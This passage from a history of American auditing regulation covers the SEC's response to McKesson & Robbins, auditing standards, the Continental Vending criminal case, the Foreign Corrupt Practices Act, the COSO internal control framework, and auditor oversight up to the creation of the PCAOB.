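The SEC also considered writing detailed rules for audits itself but, as with accounting principles in 1938, left the job to the profession for as long as the profession did it. It recommended that shareholders elect the auditor, and that a committee of non-officer directors make management's nominations for auditor and arrange the engagement, much as audit committees do today.

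### The first Statement on Auditing Procedure

The Institute's council approved new procedures on May 9, 1939, two weeks after the hearings ended and before the SEC issued its report. The final version appeared that October as the first of a numbered series, later collected in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). The drafting committee maintained that existing methods had "with very few exceptions" proved sufficient, and it presented the changes as a response to public demand.

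Two procedures became "generally accepted." Where inventory was a material part of the accounts, the auditor had to attend the count and satisfy himself that the company's methods were sound. Where customers' debts were a significant part of the assets, he had to confirm them by writing to the customers, though he could choose how many and which. Both duties applied "wherever practicable and reasonable." An auditor who left out a practicable step had to make a clear exception in his report, even if other evidence had satisfied him. If the step was impracticable and he had satisfied himself in some other way, he did not have to disclose the omission. The May version had required disclosure in that case too, but the committee dropped the requirement because readers took such remarks to mean that something was wrong with the accounts.

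The committee also defended testing by sample, since checking everything would cost most businesses far more than it was worth. It expected the company's own controls to catch most irregularities. An auditor could assume that the client's people were honest unless something made him suspicious. He then had to extend his work until he had settled the matter, a duty that became important in court thirty years later.

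"Practicable and reasonable" could have excused almost anything, so the committee soon had to say what the phrase meant in particular cases. In December 1939 it considered a company that wanted its auditors to stay at head office, although its branches held more than 90 percent of the customer accounts and about 60 percent of the stock. The committee said the auditors should give no opinion. Two months later it took up department stores, to which housewives owed thousands of small debts. The auditor could send letters that asked for a reply only if the balance was wrong. This evidence is cheap but rather weak, because a customer who throws the letter away is counted as agreeing with the balance.

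### The 1941 rule

In its McKesson report, the SEC had said that an auditor should certify that his examination at least met professional requirements. Late in 1940 it was working on a rule to require this. The draft survives in *Memorandum for American Institute of Accountants* (January 7, 1941), which an adviser wrote for the Institute. It would have required the auditor to certify whether he had made the audit "in accordance with generally accepted auditing standards, if any, applicable to the particular case."

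The words "if any" look like an admission that the SEC was about to make auditors vouch for compliance with standards that might not exist. Or the SEC may have accepted that standards existed and meant only that some audits would raise questions that none of them covered.

The Institute's adviser was more worried about the change from opinion to fact. An auditor who gives an honest opinion on reasonable grounds has a good defense even if the opinion proves mistaken, but good faith may not protect him if he misstates a fact. The adviser imagined a trial in which other accountants testified that a certain procedure was generally accepted and applied to the case. The jury would then have to find against an auditor who had skipped it, however sensible his reasons. Auditors would therefore carry out procedures they thought pointless, to be safe. According to the memorandum, the SEC wanted a statement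 of fact because it would provide an objective test and make the rule easier to enforce.

The SEC adopted the rule on February 5, 1941, with effect from March 1. The final text, in the SEC's *Amendment of Rules 2-02 and 3-07 of Regulation S-X* (1941), differs from the draft in a few places:

| | Draft in the January memorandum | Rule adopted in February |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor does | "shall certify whether" the audit met the standards | "shall state whether" it did |
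| Which standards | Those, "if any, applicable to the particular case" | Those "applicable in the circumstances" |
| Omitted procedures | Name each generally accepted procedure omitted for significant items, and give reasons | Much the same, for procedures "generally recognized as normal" |

So the SEC dropped "if any" but kept the statement of fact. It defined the standards by existing practice rather than listing them. They were the procedures that skilled accountants ordinarily used and that authoritative bodies prescribed, applied competently by properly trained people.

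On February 14 the Institute's committee tried again, writing to the SEC that no auditor could state as a fact that he had met a standard which was "undefined and indefinable." It asked permission to put "In our opinion" in front of the sentence. A week later the SEC's chief accountant, William Werntz, refused. He reasoned that a man who held himself out as an expert auditor already implied that he worked to professional standards, and could therefore state it outright.

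From March 1941, auditors of companies that filed with the SEC normally signed a statement that they had made their examination "in accordance with generally accepted auditing standards applicable in the circumstances," and that it included every procedure they considered necessary. They still gave their view of the accounts as an opinion, but they stated as fact that they had met the standards.

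The committee then had to explain to its members what they were signing. In March it distinguished standards from procedures, which it admitted the profession had not done clearly before. Standards were the principles that determined how much and what kind of evidence an auditor needed, and procedures were the ways of getting it. For example, the standard for checking the prices at which a company valued its stock was to obtain reasonable evidence that the company had used an accepted basis. The procedures could include looking at purchase invoices, published prices or later sales. The committee took the new sentence to mean that the audit would meet the requirements competent auditors would have thought necessary in the same case.

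The American Institute of Accountants' *Tentative statement of auditing standards* (1947) was the profession's first general statement of the standards. The 43-page document came six years after the rule, a delay probably explained in part by the war. In the meantime, auditors certified as a fact that they had followed standards that nobody had written down as a whole.

The certificate still had some meaning. Auditors had the 1936 bulletin, a growing series of statements on particular problems, and two fixed duties on stock and customer debts. If someone sued, other accountants could testify about normal practice, much as doctors do in a malpractice case. But a certificate based on custom was no more reliable than the custom itself. Price Waterhouse had largely followed the accepted procedures of its day and had still certified $19 million of imaginary assets. An investor in 1943 also had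 no document setting out what the auditor had promised.

### The ten standards

The 1947 statement contained nine standards, which the Institute's members approved in 1948. They added a tenth in 1949. Three concern the auditor personally:

1. The auditor must have adequate training and skill.
2. He must be independent in his attitude to the client.
3. He must take due professional care.

Three concern the field work, which is the examination itself:

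4. He must plan the work adequately and supervise his assistants properly.
5. He must study the company's internal control and decide from this how much to test.
6. He must gather enough sound evidence to support an opinion, by inspection, observation, inquiry and confirmation.

Four concern the report:

7. He must state whether the accounts follow GAAP.
8. He must state whether the company has applied the same principles as in the year before.
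9. If the disclosures in the accounts are not reasonably adequate, he must say so. Otherwise readers may assume that they are.
10. He must give an opinion on the accounts as a whole or explain why he cannot. Wherever his name appears with a company's accounts, he must make clear what examination he made, if any, and how much responsibility he takes.

Several of these standards address complaints from the McKesson inquiry. The SEC had found that many accountants reviewed internal control far too casually, and the fifth standard forbids this. The sixth makes evidence from outside the company's books a normal part of an audit.

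Still, the list is short, and most of it depends on words such as "adequate," "due" and "reasonable." According to an outline from GAO, the federal government's audit agency, the ideas of materiality and relative risk also underlie all ten standards. An auditor should do more work where an error is more likely or would matter more to a reader. These ideas help auditors decide where to spend their time, but not when they have done enough.

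The Institute filled in the detail over the next half century. It codified its first 24 statements in 1951, published a longer booklet on the standards in 1954, and combined most of this material in Statement No. 33 in 1963. A new series, the Statements on Auditing Standards, followed in the 1970s. The rules on asking customers to confirm their debts show how the standards became more specific. In 1939 auditors had to do this where it was practicable and reasonable. By the 1990s, as Foster and Strauch describe, they had to do it unless the debts were immaterial, they expected too few useful replies, or other evidence and a low risk of error made the letters unnecessary. Auditors still had to judge whether one of these three exceptions applied. The Institute kept writing these standards until the PCAOB took over the job for public companies after 2002.

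### United States v. Simon

*United States v. Simon* tested whether auditors who followed their profession's standards could still be convicted of a crime. The SEC later cited the case when it explained what executives certify. The defendants were three accountants at Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, one of the largest firms: Carl Simon, a senior partner; Robert Kaiser, a junior partner; and Melvin Fishman, a senior associate. They had audited the Continental Vending Machine Corporation for the year ending in September 1962.

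Continental's president, Harold Roth, was using the company's money to pay for his dealings in the stock market. Continental lent money to an affiliate, Valley Commercial, which Roth also ran, and Valley lent it to Roth. By February 1963 Valley owed Continental $3.9 million and could not repay it, because Roth could not repay Valley. The auditors knew they could not approve accounts that showed an uncollectible debt as an asset. Roth offered securities as collateral, and they accepted. *United States v. Simon* (Friendly, 1969), the federal appeals court's opinion, compares the footnote readers got with the one the government said they should have had.

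| | The published footnote | The government's version |
|---|---|---|
| Could Valley repay? | No mention | No, because it had lent about the same sum to Roth, who could not repay it |
| How much debt needed cover? | The debt minus about $1 million that Continental owed Valley | The full $3.9 million |
| What was the collateral? | "Certain marketable securities" worth more than the net debt | Securities worth $2,978,000, about 80 percent of them Continental's own stock and convertible debt |

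The subtraction in the second row was an error. Valley had pledged Continental's $1 million of notes to two banks, so Continental would have to pay the banks whether or not Valley paid Continental. The subtraction made the collateral appear to just cover the debt, when it fell about $900,000 short. The kind of collateral mattered even more, because Continental's own stock would lose its value just when Continental needed the money. The company mailed the accounts on February 20, 1963. By February 25 the collateral had fallen to $395,000, and two days later the government padlocked the plant.

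Eight leading accountants testified for the defense that, apart from the subtraction, the footnote was consistent with both GAAP and generally accepted auditing standards. Seven thought that mentioning Roth's borrowing would have been wrong, since the accounts were about Continental's finances, not what Valley did with its money. They also feared a precedent that would require auditors to trace every loan to an affiliate. Only two accountants, both from the SEC, testified for the prosecution, and the appeals court admitted that they hardly compared with the defense witnesses in experience or eminence.

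The defendants asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the accounts were unfair under GAAP and the defendants had willfully disregarded GAAP. He refused. The jury had to decide whether the accounts fairly presented Continental's position and, if not, whether the auditors had acted in good faith. Compliance with professional standards could be "very persuasive" evidence for the auditors but was not necessarily conclusive. The jury convicted all three. The judge fined Simon $7,000 and the others $5,000 each, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in November 1969.

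Friendly wrote in the opinion that accounting principles guide an accountant in the usual case, where he has no reason to doubt that a company's managers are honest. But these auditors knew that the president had been looting the company. Friendly wrote that the public's reliance on an auditor's certificate would be "a snare and a delusion" if the auditor could certify accounts without revealing looting he knew about.

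The court's ruling was close to what the Institute had written in 1939, when it allowed auditors to rely on a client's honesty only until something made them suspicious. In its letter accepting the Continental audit, Lybrand had promised to extend its work if that happened. The expert witnesses described ordinary practice and could not point to a specific rule that allowed an auditor to keep quiet about known looting. Friendly noted this and limited his ruling to testimony of that kind. He left open how much a precise written rule would protect an auditor whose situation it covered.

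*Federal Criminal and Administrative Controls for Auditors*, a law review note published while the appeal was pending, argued that an accountant who follows his profession's standards in good faith should face no criminal liability. Otherwise, it warned, courts might stretch the word "willful" to punish carelessness. The note found only five federal prosecutions of auditors. In an English case of 1931, the auditor was acquitted after three accountants testified that they would have certified the same accounts in the same form. Simon and his two colleagues had no financial motive, and their trial judge said that he would have been more lenient than the jury. But the note made an exception for an accountant who follows the letter of the standards while knowing that this will help to deceive people, which is close to what the jury decided Simon and his colleagues had done.

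The ruling therefore left auditors with more protection than the convictions suggest. Friendly agreed that an auditor ordinarily has no duty to find out what an affiliate has done with borrowed money, or even to report that the affiliate lent some of it to an executive of both companies. An auditor who followed the standards and never learned of the looting would have had a strong defense. In 1941 the Institute's adviser had feared that testimony about accepted practice would bind a jury and make it find against an honest auditor. By 1968 such testimony favored the auditors on trial, and they asked for the jury to be bound by it.

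## How did internal control become something a company could be measured against?

By 1948 American auditors had agreed to study a client's internal control before deciding how much to test. They had no agreed definition of internal control, and they did not have to grade it. An auditor who found poor controls could test more transactions and still approve the accounts. Congress made adequate accounting controls a legal duty in 1977, but until 1992 companies had no generally accepted criteria for judging whether their controls were adequate.

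### The accountants' definitions, 1936 to 1972

*Internal control* (Hay, 1993) traces how the Institute's definition of the term grew and shrank. In 1936 the Institute defined it narrowly, as the methods a company used to protect its cash and other assets and to check its bookkeeping. In 1949 one of its committees broadened the definition to cover a company's whole plan of organization and all the coordinated methods it used to safeguard assets, check its accounting data, promote efficiency and get people to follow managers' policies. The last two purposes extended internal control beyond accounting, so that poor factory scheduling, for example, counted as a control problem.

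Auditors already relied on their clients' controls so that they could test samples, and a wartime staff shortage had given them another reason to. But an auditor didn't need to know whether the factory was efficient, and in 1957 critics warned that the broad definition could increase auditors' legal liability. A 1952 survey of firms suggested that auditors weren't applying the definition.

In 1958 the committee divided internal control into accounting controls and administrative controls. Accounting controls, such as requiring two signatures on a check, protected assets and kept the financial records reliable. Administrative controls, such as timing workers on an assembly line, promoted efficiency and adherence to policy. Auditors were mainly responsible for studying the accounting controls.

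"Safeguarding of assets" could still mean several things. Stringer (1970), in *Conceptual aspects of internal control evaluation*, set out three readings for the Institute's members:

- On the widest, any decision that lost money was a control failure, including a decision to sell a product too cheaply.
- On the narrowest, only deliberate wrongdoing counted.
- The middle reading covered losses from mistakes or dishonesty in handling transactions, such as an unbilled sale, an overpaid supplier or stolen stock.

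The committee chose the middle reading and rewrote the definition around the steps of a transaction. Someone authorizes it, someone carries it out, someone records it, and the company keeps track of the resulting assets. The controls had to give only reasonable assurance, because a control should be worth what it costs. No one should be able both to make an error and to hide it. For example, a cashier who also keeps the record of what customers owe can pocket a payment and mark the debt as paid.

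The Institute adopted a version of this text in 1972. The text was meant to define the limits of the auditor's job, and it gave company managers no method for judging their own controls.

### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

The Watergate investigation led to the discovery that more than 400 companies had made questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million. Many had hidden the money in secret funds outside their books. Congress responded in December 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which outlawed bribing foreign officials. The act also included accounting provisions that the SEC had asked for, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Landmark Corporate Governance Reforms*.

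Under those provisions, a public company must keep reasonably detailed and accurate books. It must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things:

1. Employees carry out transactions only as management has authorized.
2. The company records transactions so that it can prepare accounts under GAAP and keep track of its assets.
3. People get access to assets only with management's authorization.
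4. The company compares its recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and acts on any differences.

The SEC's *Report to Congress on the Accounting Profession and the Commission's Oversight Role* (1980) explains that Congress took these almost word for word from the auditing standards. Accountants had written them to decide what an auditor should study, but they now determined whether a company was breaking the law.

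The first full trial under the internal control provisions of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act shows how far a court could apply them. World-Wide Coin Investments was a Georgia coin dealer whose controls collapsed after a new owner took over in 1979. Employees left the vault unguarded and had access to presigned checks. More than $1.7 million in checks went to the owner, his other companies or "cash" without adequate records. The business shrank from 40 employees and over $2 million in assets to three employees and less than $500,000.

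In *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments, Ltd* (1983), a federal district court found that the company had violated the Act. The judge held that the duty covered even small transactions and that the SEC did not have to prove intent. He also wrote that there were "no specific standards by which to evaluate the sufficiency of controls," and that knowledgeable people could therefore reach totally different conclusions. For that reason, he wanted courts to limit such rulings to the facts of each case. The judge could easily find fault with an unguarded vault, but his ruling did little to help an ordinary company decide whether its controls were good enough.

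In 1988 Congress defined "reasonable assurances" by asking how much certainty a prudent official would want when handling his own business. It also limited criminal liability to people who knowingly evaded controls, failed to implement them or falsified records. The definition set how careful a company had to be, but Congress did not specify how to test a company's controls.

Roudaki (2016), in *Accounting, the cost of corruption and abuse of power*, calls the Act largely symbolic because few cases went to trial and most penalties were small. The small number of trials is weak evidence by itself, since the Georgia court noted that most other defendants had settled. Even so, a company had little reason to fear prosecution for merely mediocre controls.

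### Asking managers to report

In 1978 the Cohen Commission, which the Institute had set up to study auditors' responsibilities, recommended that managers publish a statement with the accounts in which they accepted responsibility for the figures and assessed the company's accounting controls. An association of financial executives endorsed the idea, and a growing number of companies published such statements voluntarily.

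The SEC tried to make them compulsory in April 1979. It proposed two stages:

- For year-end accounts after mid-December 1979, managers would give an opinion on whether their controls provided reasonable assurance on that date. They would also disclose any uncorrected material weakness that their auditors had reported to them.
- A year later, the opinion would cover the whole year, and an independent accountant would have to examine it and report on it.

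Companies objected strongly. The SEC had copied the four control objectives from the 1977 Act, so a manager who reported inadequate controls might be admitting to a violation. Critics suspected that the SEC intended this. They also complained about the report's cost and unclear scope, and asked the SEC not to cut short voluntary efforts.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 1980 and promised to revisit the issue by the spring of 1982. Its chairman, Harold M. Williams, supported the withdrawal. In *Opening Statement of the Honorable Harold M. Williams* (1980), he conceded that companies had not traditionally evaluated their accounting controls systematically. He still urged them to document their controls, because the legal question would usually come up only after something had gone wrong. A company with good records could then argue that the failure was an isolated lapse.

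The next push came from the Treadway Commission, which five accounting and finance bodies set up in 1985 after a series of financial reporting frauds. James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner, led it. In its 1987 report, the commission recommended that every public company publish a management report. The commission also found that people disagreed about what internal control was, and asked its five sponsors to produce a common reference point.

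The SEC acted on the first recommendation before the sponsors had carried out the second. In July 1988 it proposed that managers assess the effectiveness of their controls, this time with only a light role for the auditor. Akers (1991), in *SEC Proposed Rules on Report of Management Responsibilities*, analyzed the 115 comment letters. Most writers supported the basic idea, and about 40 percent already published a report of some kind. But about 80 percent of those who addressed the assessment of effectiveness opposed it, mainly because the SEC had offered no definite criteria. They predicted that managers would either publish boilerplate or mislead readers who didn't know what criteria the managers had used.

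The SEC never adopted that proposal either. The companies wanted to avoid the work and the liability, but their prediction was reasonable, because two managers could both have called their controls effective and meant quite different things.

### The banks go first

In December 1991, after the savings and loan crisis had closed hundreds of lenders, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act (FDICIA). The law required larger banks, which regulators defined as those with at least $500 million in assets, to file an annual report signed by the chief executive and the chief accounting or financial officer. In it, these officers took responsibility for the bank's controls over financial reporting and assessed whether those controls were effective at the end of the year. An independent accountant then had to attest to the assessment.

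The Treadway Commission's sponsors published a first draft of their criteria in March 1991 but did not finish them until September 1992, about nine months after Congress imposed the duty. The gap did little harm because the duty applied only to financial years beginning after 1992. Winters and Guy (1992) report in *Internal control* that the bank regulators had also indicated that they would use the new criteria to judge both the managers' and the accountants' assessments.

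FDICIA was in effect a trial run for section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 combines the same two steps and repeats FDICIA's phrase "internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting." The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* reports that when the PCAOB's staff wrote their first standard for auditing controls, they met bank regulators to review how banks had complied.

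Banks were an easy place to start requiring reports on internal control, because government examiners already inspected them and their businesses resembled one another more than those of public companies in general. Their experience could show that managers and auditors were able to produce the reports, but it was a poorer guide to what the reports would cost a manufacturer with plants in twenty countries.

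### The COSO framework

The five sponsors became known as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). They represented public accountants, accounting professors, financial executives, internal auditors and management accountants. They hired the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to write the criteria. Richard Steinberg, the lead author, recalled in the broadcast discussion *COSO at 30 Years* (COSO, 2015) that his team expected the work to take a year. It took three, and more than a thousand people contributed through interviews, questionnaires, workshops and field tests.

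COSO's *Internal control, integrated framework* (1992) defines internal control as a process, carried out by a company's directors, managers and other staff, that should give reasonable assurance of meeting objectives of three kinds:

- **Operations:** the company runs effectively and efficiently, and protects its resources.
- **Financial reporting:** its published accounts are reliable.
- **Compliance:** it obeys the laws and regulations that apply to it.

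This definition was about as broad as the accountants' definition of 1949, but it allows a company or auditor to assess the controls for one kind of objective alone. Managers who report on controls over financial reporting don't have to vouch for the efficiency of the factory. This largely resolved the old dispute about scope.

The framework then sets out five components, all of which a company needs for each kind of objective:

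1. The *control environment* is the setting in which people work. It includes their integrity and competence, the example that senior managers set, how the company assigns authority, and how closely the directors pay attention.
2. *Risk assessment* means identifying what could prevent the company from meeting its objectives and deciding how to manage it. Managers must set the objectives first, and must watch for changes that create new risks.
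3. *Control activities* are the specific policies and procedures that deal with those risks, such as approvals, reconciliations, physical security and splitting a job between two people.
4. *Information and communication* means getting the right facts to the right people in time. Employees need to understand their own part in the system and have a way to report problems upward.
5. *Monitoring* means checking over time that the other components still work, and reporting serious faults to senior managers and the board.

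Late in the project, an adviser asked how the objectives, the components and the parts of a business fitted together. Steinberg drew a cube on a flip chart, with one of the three along each dimension. After conferring for a minute or two, the advisers said they would recommend accepting the report if it included the cube, which accounting students have learned ever since.

Under the framework, a company's controls are effective for one kind of objective if all five components are present and working, and if its directors and managers have reasonable assurance about that objective. For financial reporting, they need reasonable assurance that the company is preparing its published accounts reliably. The assessment applies to a particular point in time. The framework does not prescribe particular procedures, so a small company can pass with informal controls. It also doesn't produce a score,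 so someone has to judge whether each component is good enough.

### Recording a sale

Imagine a company that makes industrial pumps and earns $10 million a year before tax. Each extra dollar of sales adds 40 cents to its profit. Under its contracts and GAAP, a sale counts on the day the pump leaves the warehouse. Its financial year ends on December 31, and its managers consider a $500,000 error in the year's profit material.

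| Component | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Control environment | The chief executive and directors make clear that they would rather miss a sales target than count a sale early. The accountant who records sales does not work for the sales manager, whose bonus depends on them. |
| Risk assessment | Managers ask how recorded sales could be wrong. They single out the end of the year, when sales staff could earn a bonus by counting January's shipments in December. |
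| Control activities | The billing system issues an invoice only after the warehouse has entered a shipment. In January, an accountant who had no part in the billing compares the last December invoices with the shipping records. |
| Information and communication | The warehouse numbers its shipping papers in order and sends them to the accountants the same day. Sales staff must report any side promise to a customer, such as a right to return the pump. |
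| Monitoring | Each quarter, internal auditors repeat some of the comparisons and report any failures to the finance chief and the audit committee. |

The numbered papers deal with the opposite error, where a pump leaves the warehouse and nobody records the sale. This is harder to catch because there is no entry to check. As Stringer pointed out, a cash count that agrees with the books does not prove that the company recorded all the cash it received. The accountants need independent evidence that a transaction took place, such as a missing number in the sequence. World-Wide Coin had no numbered invoices for sales over the counter, so it could not match the cash it received with the coins it sold.

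A control can fail because of its design or because of how people operate it. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, issued in 2004, a deficiency exists when a control does not allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. Suppose the accountant forgets to make the January comparison at a small warehouse, which ships at most $60,000 of pumps in the first week of the year. The design is fine, but the control did not operate, so there is a deficiency. It is almost certainly not a material weakness, because counting all of those sales too early would have overstated the company's profit by at most $24,000.

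Suppose the billing system lets the sales manager bypass the shipping check, and nobody makes the January comparison at the main warehouse. That warehouse ships $3 million of pumps in the first week of January. Recording all of those sales in December would overstate the year's profit by $1.2 million, or 12 percent. Since 2007, the SEC has treated controls as having a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that they would miss a material misstatement, so the pump maker has one. The weakness exists even if the sales manager never used the bypass and the accounts are correct, because the test is whether the controls could have let a material misstatement through.

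Another control might change the answer. Suppose the finance chief compares the year's total recorded sales with total shipments and investigates any gap above $500,000. An error below that threshold would overstate profit by at most $200,000. If the check is reliable, the fault is probably too small to be a material weakness.

None of this would stop a chief executive who told the warehouse manager to backdate the shipping papers and the accountant to accept them. The invoices would then match the papers perfectly, much as the forged documents did at McKesson & Robbins. COSO was open about this. It listed several limits that apply to any system of control:

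- People make mistakes and use poor judgment.
- Two or more people can work together to get around a control.
- Managers can override the system.
- Companies have limited resources and must weigh each control against its cost.

The framework's main safeguard against management override was an active board, with good internal auditors and employees who could report problems to the top. These safeguards are hard to grade. Winters and Guy, who worked for the accountants' institute, asked what would count as a material weakness in integrity or ethical values. An auditor can count missed comparisons at a warehouse, but has no similar way to measure a chief executive's honesty. The framework's guidance was therefore least precise on the part of the system that matters most when the chief executive is dishonest.

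They saw a similar problem with the other two kinds of objective, operations and compliance. Accountants had long experience of judging controls over financial reporting, and they could measure a fault against a material misstatement. For operations and compliance, they had very little experience and no accepted idea of a material weakness. Regulators were asking for such judgments anyway, including an auditor's opinion that an organization's controls were adequate to ensure a drug-free workplace.

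Even for financial reporting, auditors almost never reported a material weakness at the time. Winters and Guy attribute this to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, because people took a material weakness to mean that the company had broken the law. The profession had already created a milder category, the "reportable condition," so that auditors could tell clients about faults without implying a violation. The same fear had helped defeat the SEC's 1979 proposal, and it still discouraged frank reports more than ten years later.

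### Theft and the 1994 addendum

COSO had placed the protection of resources under operations, so a report limited to financial reporting could largely leave it out. If thieves emptied the pump maker's warehouse and the accountants promptly recorded the loss, the published accounts would be right, and managers could still call their controls over financial reporting effective. Yet the 1977 Act required companies to control access to their assets.

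GAO objected to this gap. In 1994 COSO issued an addendum that encouraged managers to also report publicly on their controls against unauthorized acquisition, use or disposal of assets. The SEC's 2003 definition of internal control over financial reporting has a clause on unauthorized use of assets with nearly the same wording.

The addendum set roughly the same boundary as the accountants' committee had in 1970. The report should now cover controls against theft of the pumps, but a foolish decision to sell them below cost was still a matter for management.

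### From voluntary guidance to common practice

The framework spread slowly at first. Larry Rittenberg, a former COSO chairman, said in the COSO broadcast that its effect in the 1990s was smaller than its sponsors had hoped. It appeared in textbooks and auditing standards, but outside banking most companies had no legal reason to measure themselves against it. That changed when the SEC accepted it for reports under section 404. By 2015 about 99 percent of companies filing those reports used it, according to David Landsittel, another former chairman.

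The letters of 1988 support the claim that section 404 would have been harder to carry out without the framework, but not Steinberg's stronger suggestion that Congress might never have passed it. Steinberg helped write the framework, so he is not neutral, and Congress had passed the banking law while the framework was still a draft.

COSO's 2013 revision of the framework kept the three kinds of objective and the five components, but widened the reporting objective beyond financial accounts and spelled out 17 principles that the original had mostly left implicit. A component now counts as effective only if each relevant principle is present and working. Under risk assessment, for example, a company must consider the potential for fraud, so managers at the pump maker would have to show that they had thought about who might want to count a sale early, and how.

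## Who trained, licensed and disciplined auditors before 2002?

Auditing standards left so much to judgment that they were of little use unless someone decided who was qualified to apply them and disciplined those who applied them badly. In the 1930s, many of the people doing audits had little training. Most companies closed their books on December 31, so accounting firms hired large numbers of temporary workers for the winter and let most of them go by May. The SEC deplored the practice in its McKesson & Robbins report.

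### Licenses and examinations

In 1896, New York passed the first state law licensing accountants. The law created the title of certified public accountant (CPA) and reserved it for people who met the state's requirements, but anyone could still audit a company's books without the title. Other states followed with their own laws and examinations, so the requirements for the title varied by state.

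In 1917 the American Institute of Accountants offered the states a uniform written examination, and only three state boards accepted it. Most states used it by 1937, and every state and territory did by 1952, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting and Auditing in the 1930s*. New York introduced the first degree requirement in 1929, and 19 jurisdictions still had none in 1968. When Congress required independent accountants to certify companies' accounts in 1933, the country had only about 15,000 CPAs, and they had qualified under rules that differed between states.

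The profession's leaders were partly responsible for the delay. *I Ask the Profession to Stand Still* (Doron, 2011) describes an Institute run by the big New York firms, many of whose leaders had trained in Britain and looked down on the CPA certificate. In 1919 the Institute tried to get Congress to rank its membership above a state license, and as late as 1926 it refused to limit new members to CPAs. Some CPAs had founded a rival body in 1921, but most belonged to neither organization, and the two did not merge until 1936.

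Colonel Arthur Carter of the New York state society told a Senate hearing in 1933 that public accountants audited the work of companies' own controllers. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Barkley asked who audited the public accountants.

### What each body could do to an auditor

By 2000 several organizations could punish an auditor, but none could do it both quickly and effectively. The Institute, which became the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in 1957, was still a voluntary association. At the SEC's request, a panel reviewed the whole system in 2000, and GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) followed up on its findings.

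| Body | What it could do | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| State boards of accountancy | Revoke a CPA's license, which no one else could do | Some had small budgets and poor means of investigating |
| AICPA ethics division | Order more training, or suspend or expel a member | It could not compel testimony or talk to the client company |
| AICPA committee on audit failures | Make a firm correct its quality controls | It kept the corrections secret |
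| SEC | Bring enforcement cases against auditors | It had many other priorities, and cases usually took two to three years or longer |
| Institute of Internal Auditors | Expel a member or withdraw its own certificate | Internal auditors, who work for the company they examine, need no license |

Expulsion from the AICPA did not take away a CPA's license, so an expelled member could keep practicing unless the state board also acted. State officials complained that neither the AICPA nor the SEC shared information freely, though the SEC said it did pass cases on.

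The AICPA was also slow. It had no legal power to keep its investigation files confidential, so out of fairness to the member it waited until any lawsuit or government case was over. That usually took two or three years, and its own investigation took another 18 months on average, so a decision could come about four years after the accusation. Following the panel's advice, the AICPA required firms in the meantime to dismiss an accused partner, take him off public company audits or supervise him more closely. But a partner could escape these restrictions by moving to a firm outside the AICPA's program for auditors of public companies.

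### The company pays its auditor

George O. May of Price Waterhouse had identified a deeper problem in 1926, when he wrote that auditors usually held office "at the pleasure of the officers of the company." An auditor who refuses to approve a doubtful figure may lose the client. The investors he has protected don't pay him and may never learn that he refused. Rules against owning shares in a client can't remove his desire to keep the client's business.

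Consulting work gave auditors another reason not to upset clients, because they could lose the consulting fees as well as the audit fee. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services.

The SEC and the AICPA had created an Independence Standards Board in 1997 to write rules on such conflicts. Half of its eight members were auditors. The SEC grew dissatisfied with the board's progress and issued its own rules in November 2000. It and the AICPA agreed to close the board in July 2001.

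The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later made the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It barred auditors from selling services such as bookkeeping and financial systems design to the companies they audit, and it required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another partner after five years. The company still pays for its own audit, so the Act reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

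### Peer review and the Public Oversight Board

Between 1976 and 1978, after the Penn Central Railroad had gone bankrupt in 1970 and companies had hidden foreign bribes from their auditors, congressional committees considered whether auditors needed a federal regulator. The AICPA wanted to avoid legislation, so in 1977 it created a section for firms that audited public companies. Member firms had to undergo peer review, and a Public Oversight Board, later made up of five members from outside the profession, monitored the program. Joining was voluntary until 1988, when the AICPA required it for members who audited public companies. By 2002 the section's roughly 1,300 firms audited more than 99 percent of US-based companies registered with the SEC.

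In a peer review, one accounting firm hired another to examine its quality controls, its procedures for making sure staff did audits properly. The reviewing firm had to have passed its own review. It reported its opinion to a committee of the section, which could order corrections.

Charles Bowsher, the Public Oversight Board's last chairman, told the Senate in March 2002 that early peer reviews had led to real improvements at firms large and small. But reviewers did not look at audits under investigation or in litigation, which were the ones most likely to have gone wrong. The 2000 panel also thought the AICPA's quality control standards were so general that a firm with weak practices could pass. In 1978 John Burton, a former SEC chief accountant, had warned Congress that people would probably see peer review as "a process of mutual back scratching," and according to Bowsher, that was how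 people saw it by 2002.

The Public Oversight Board could do little about this because the firms it oversaw paid for it. Bowsher testified that the AICPA's section had once cut off the Board's funding to restrict its work. GAO reports that one or more of the largest firms were reluctant to fund a review of whether they were following independence rules. In 2001 the Board received a formal charter that capped its budget at $5.2 million a year. This was more than 50 percent above its regular spending, so the cap mattered less than the firms' control over the money. The panel had recommended that the Board set its own budget and that peer reviewers treat the Board as their client instead of the firm under review, but neither change was made.

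On January 17, 2002, about six weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt announced a plan for a new oversight body. The SEC had worked out the plan with the AICPA and the five largest firms, without consulting the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the Board voted to disband, and it closed on May 1. Bowsher compared the decision to an auditor's resignation over a fundamental disagreement with a client. He asked Congress to create a regulator wholly independent of the profession. In 2000 neither the Board nor the panel had thought Congress was likely to do this.

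### What the PCAOB changed

Congress created the PCAOB that July. The SEC appoints its five full-time members, only two of whom may be CPAs. The PCAOB has four main powers:

- **Registration:** a firm must register before it can audit a public company.
- **Inspection:** PCAOB staff examine selected audits every year at firms with more than 100 public company clients, and at least every three years at the others. The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection.
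- **Discipline:** it can demand documents and testimony from registered firms, fine them, and suspend or bar firms and individuals.
- **Standard setting:** it writes the auditing and quality control standards for public company audits, subject to the SEC's approval.

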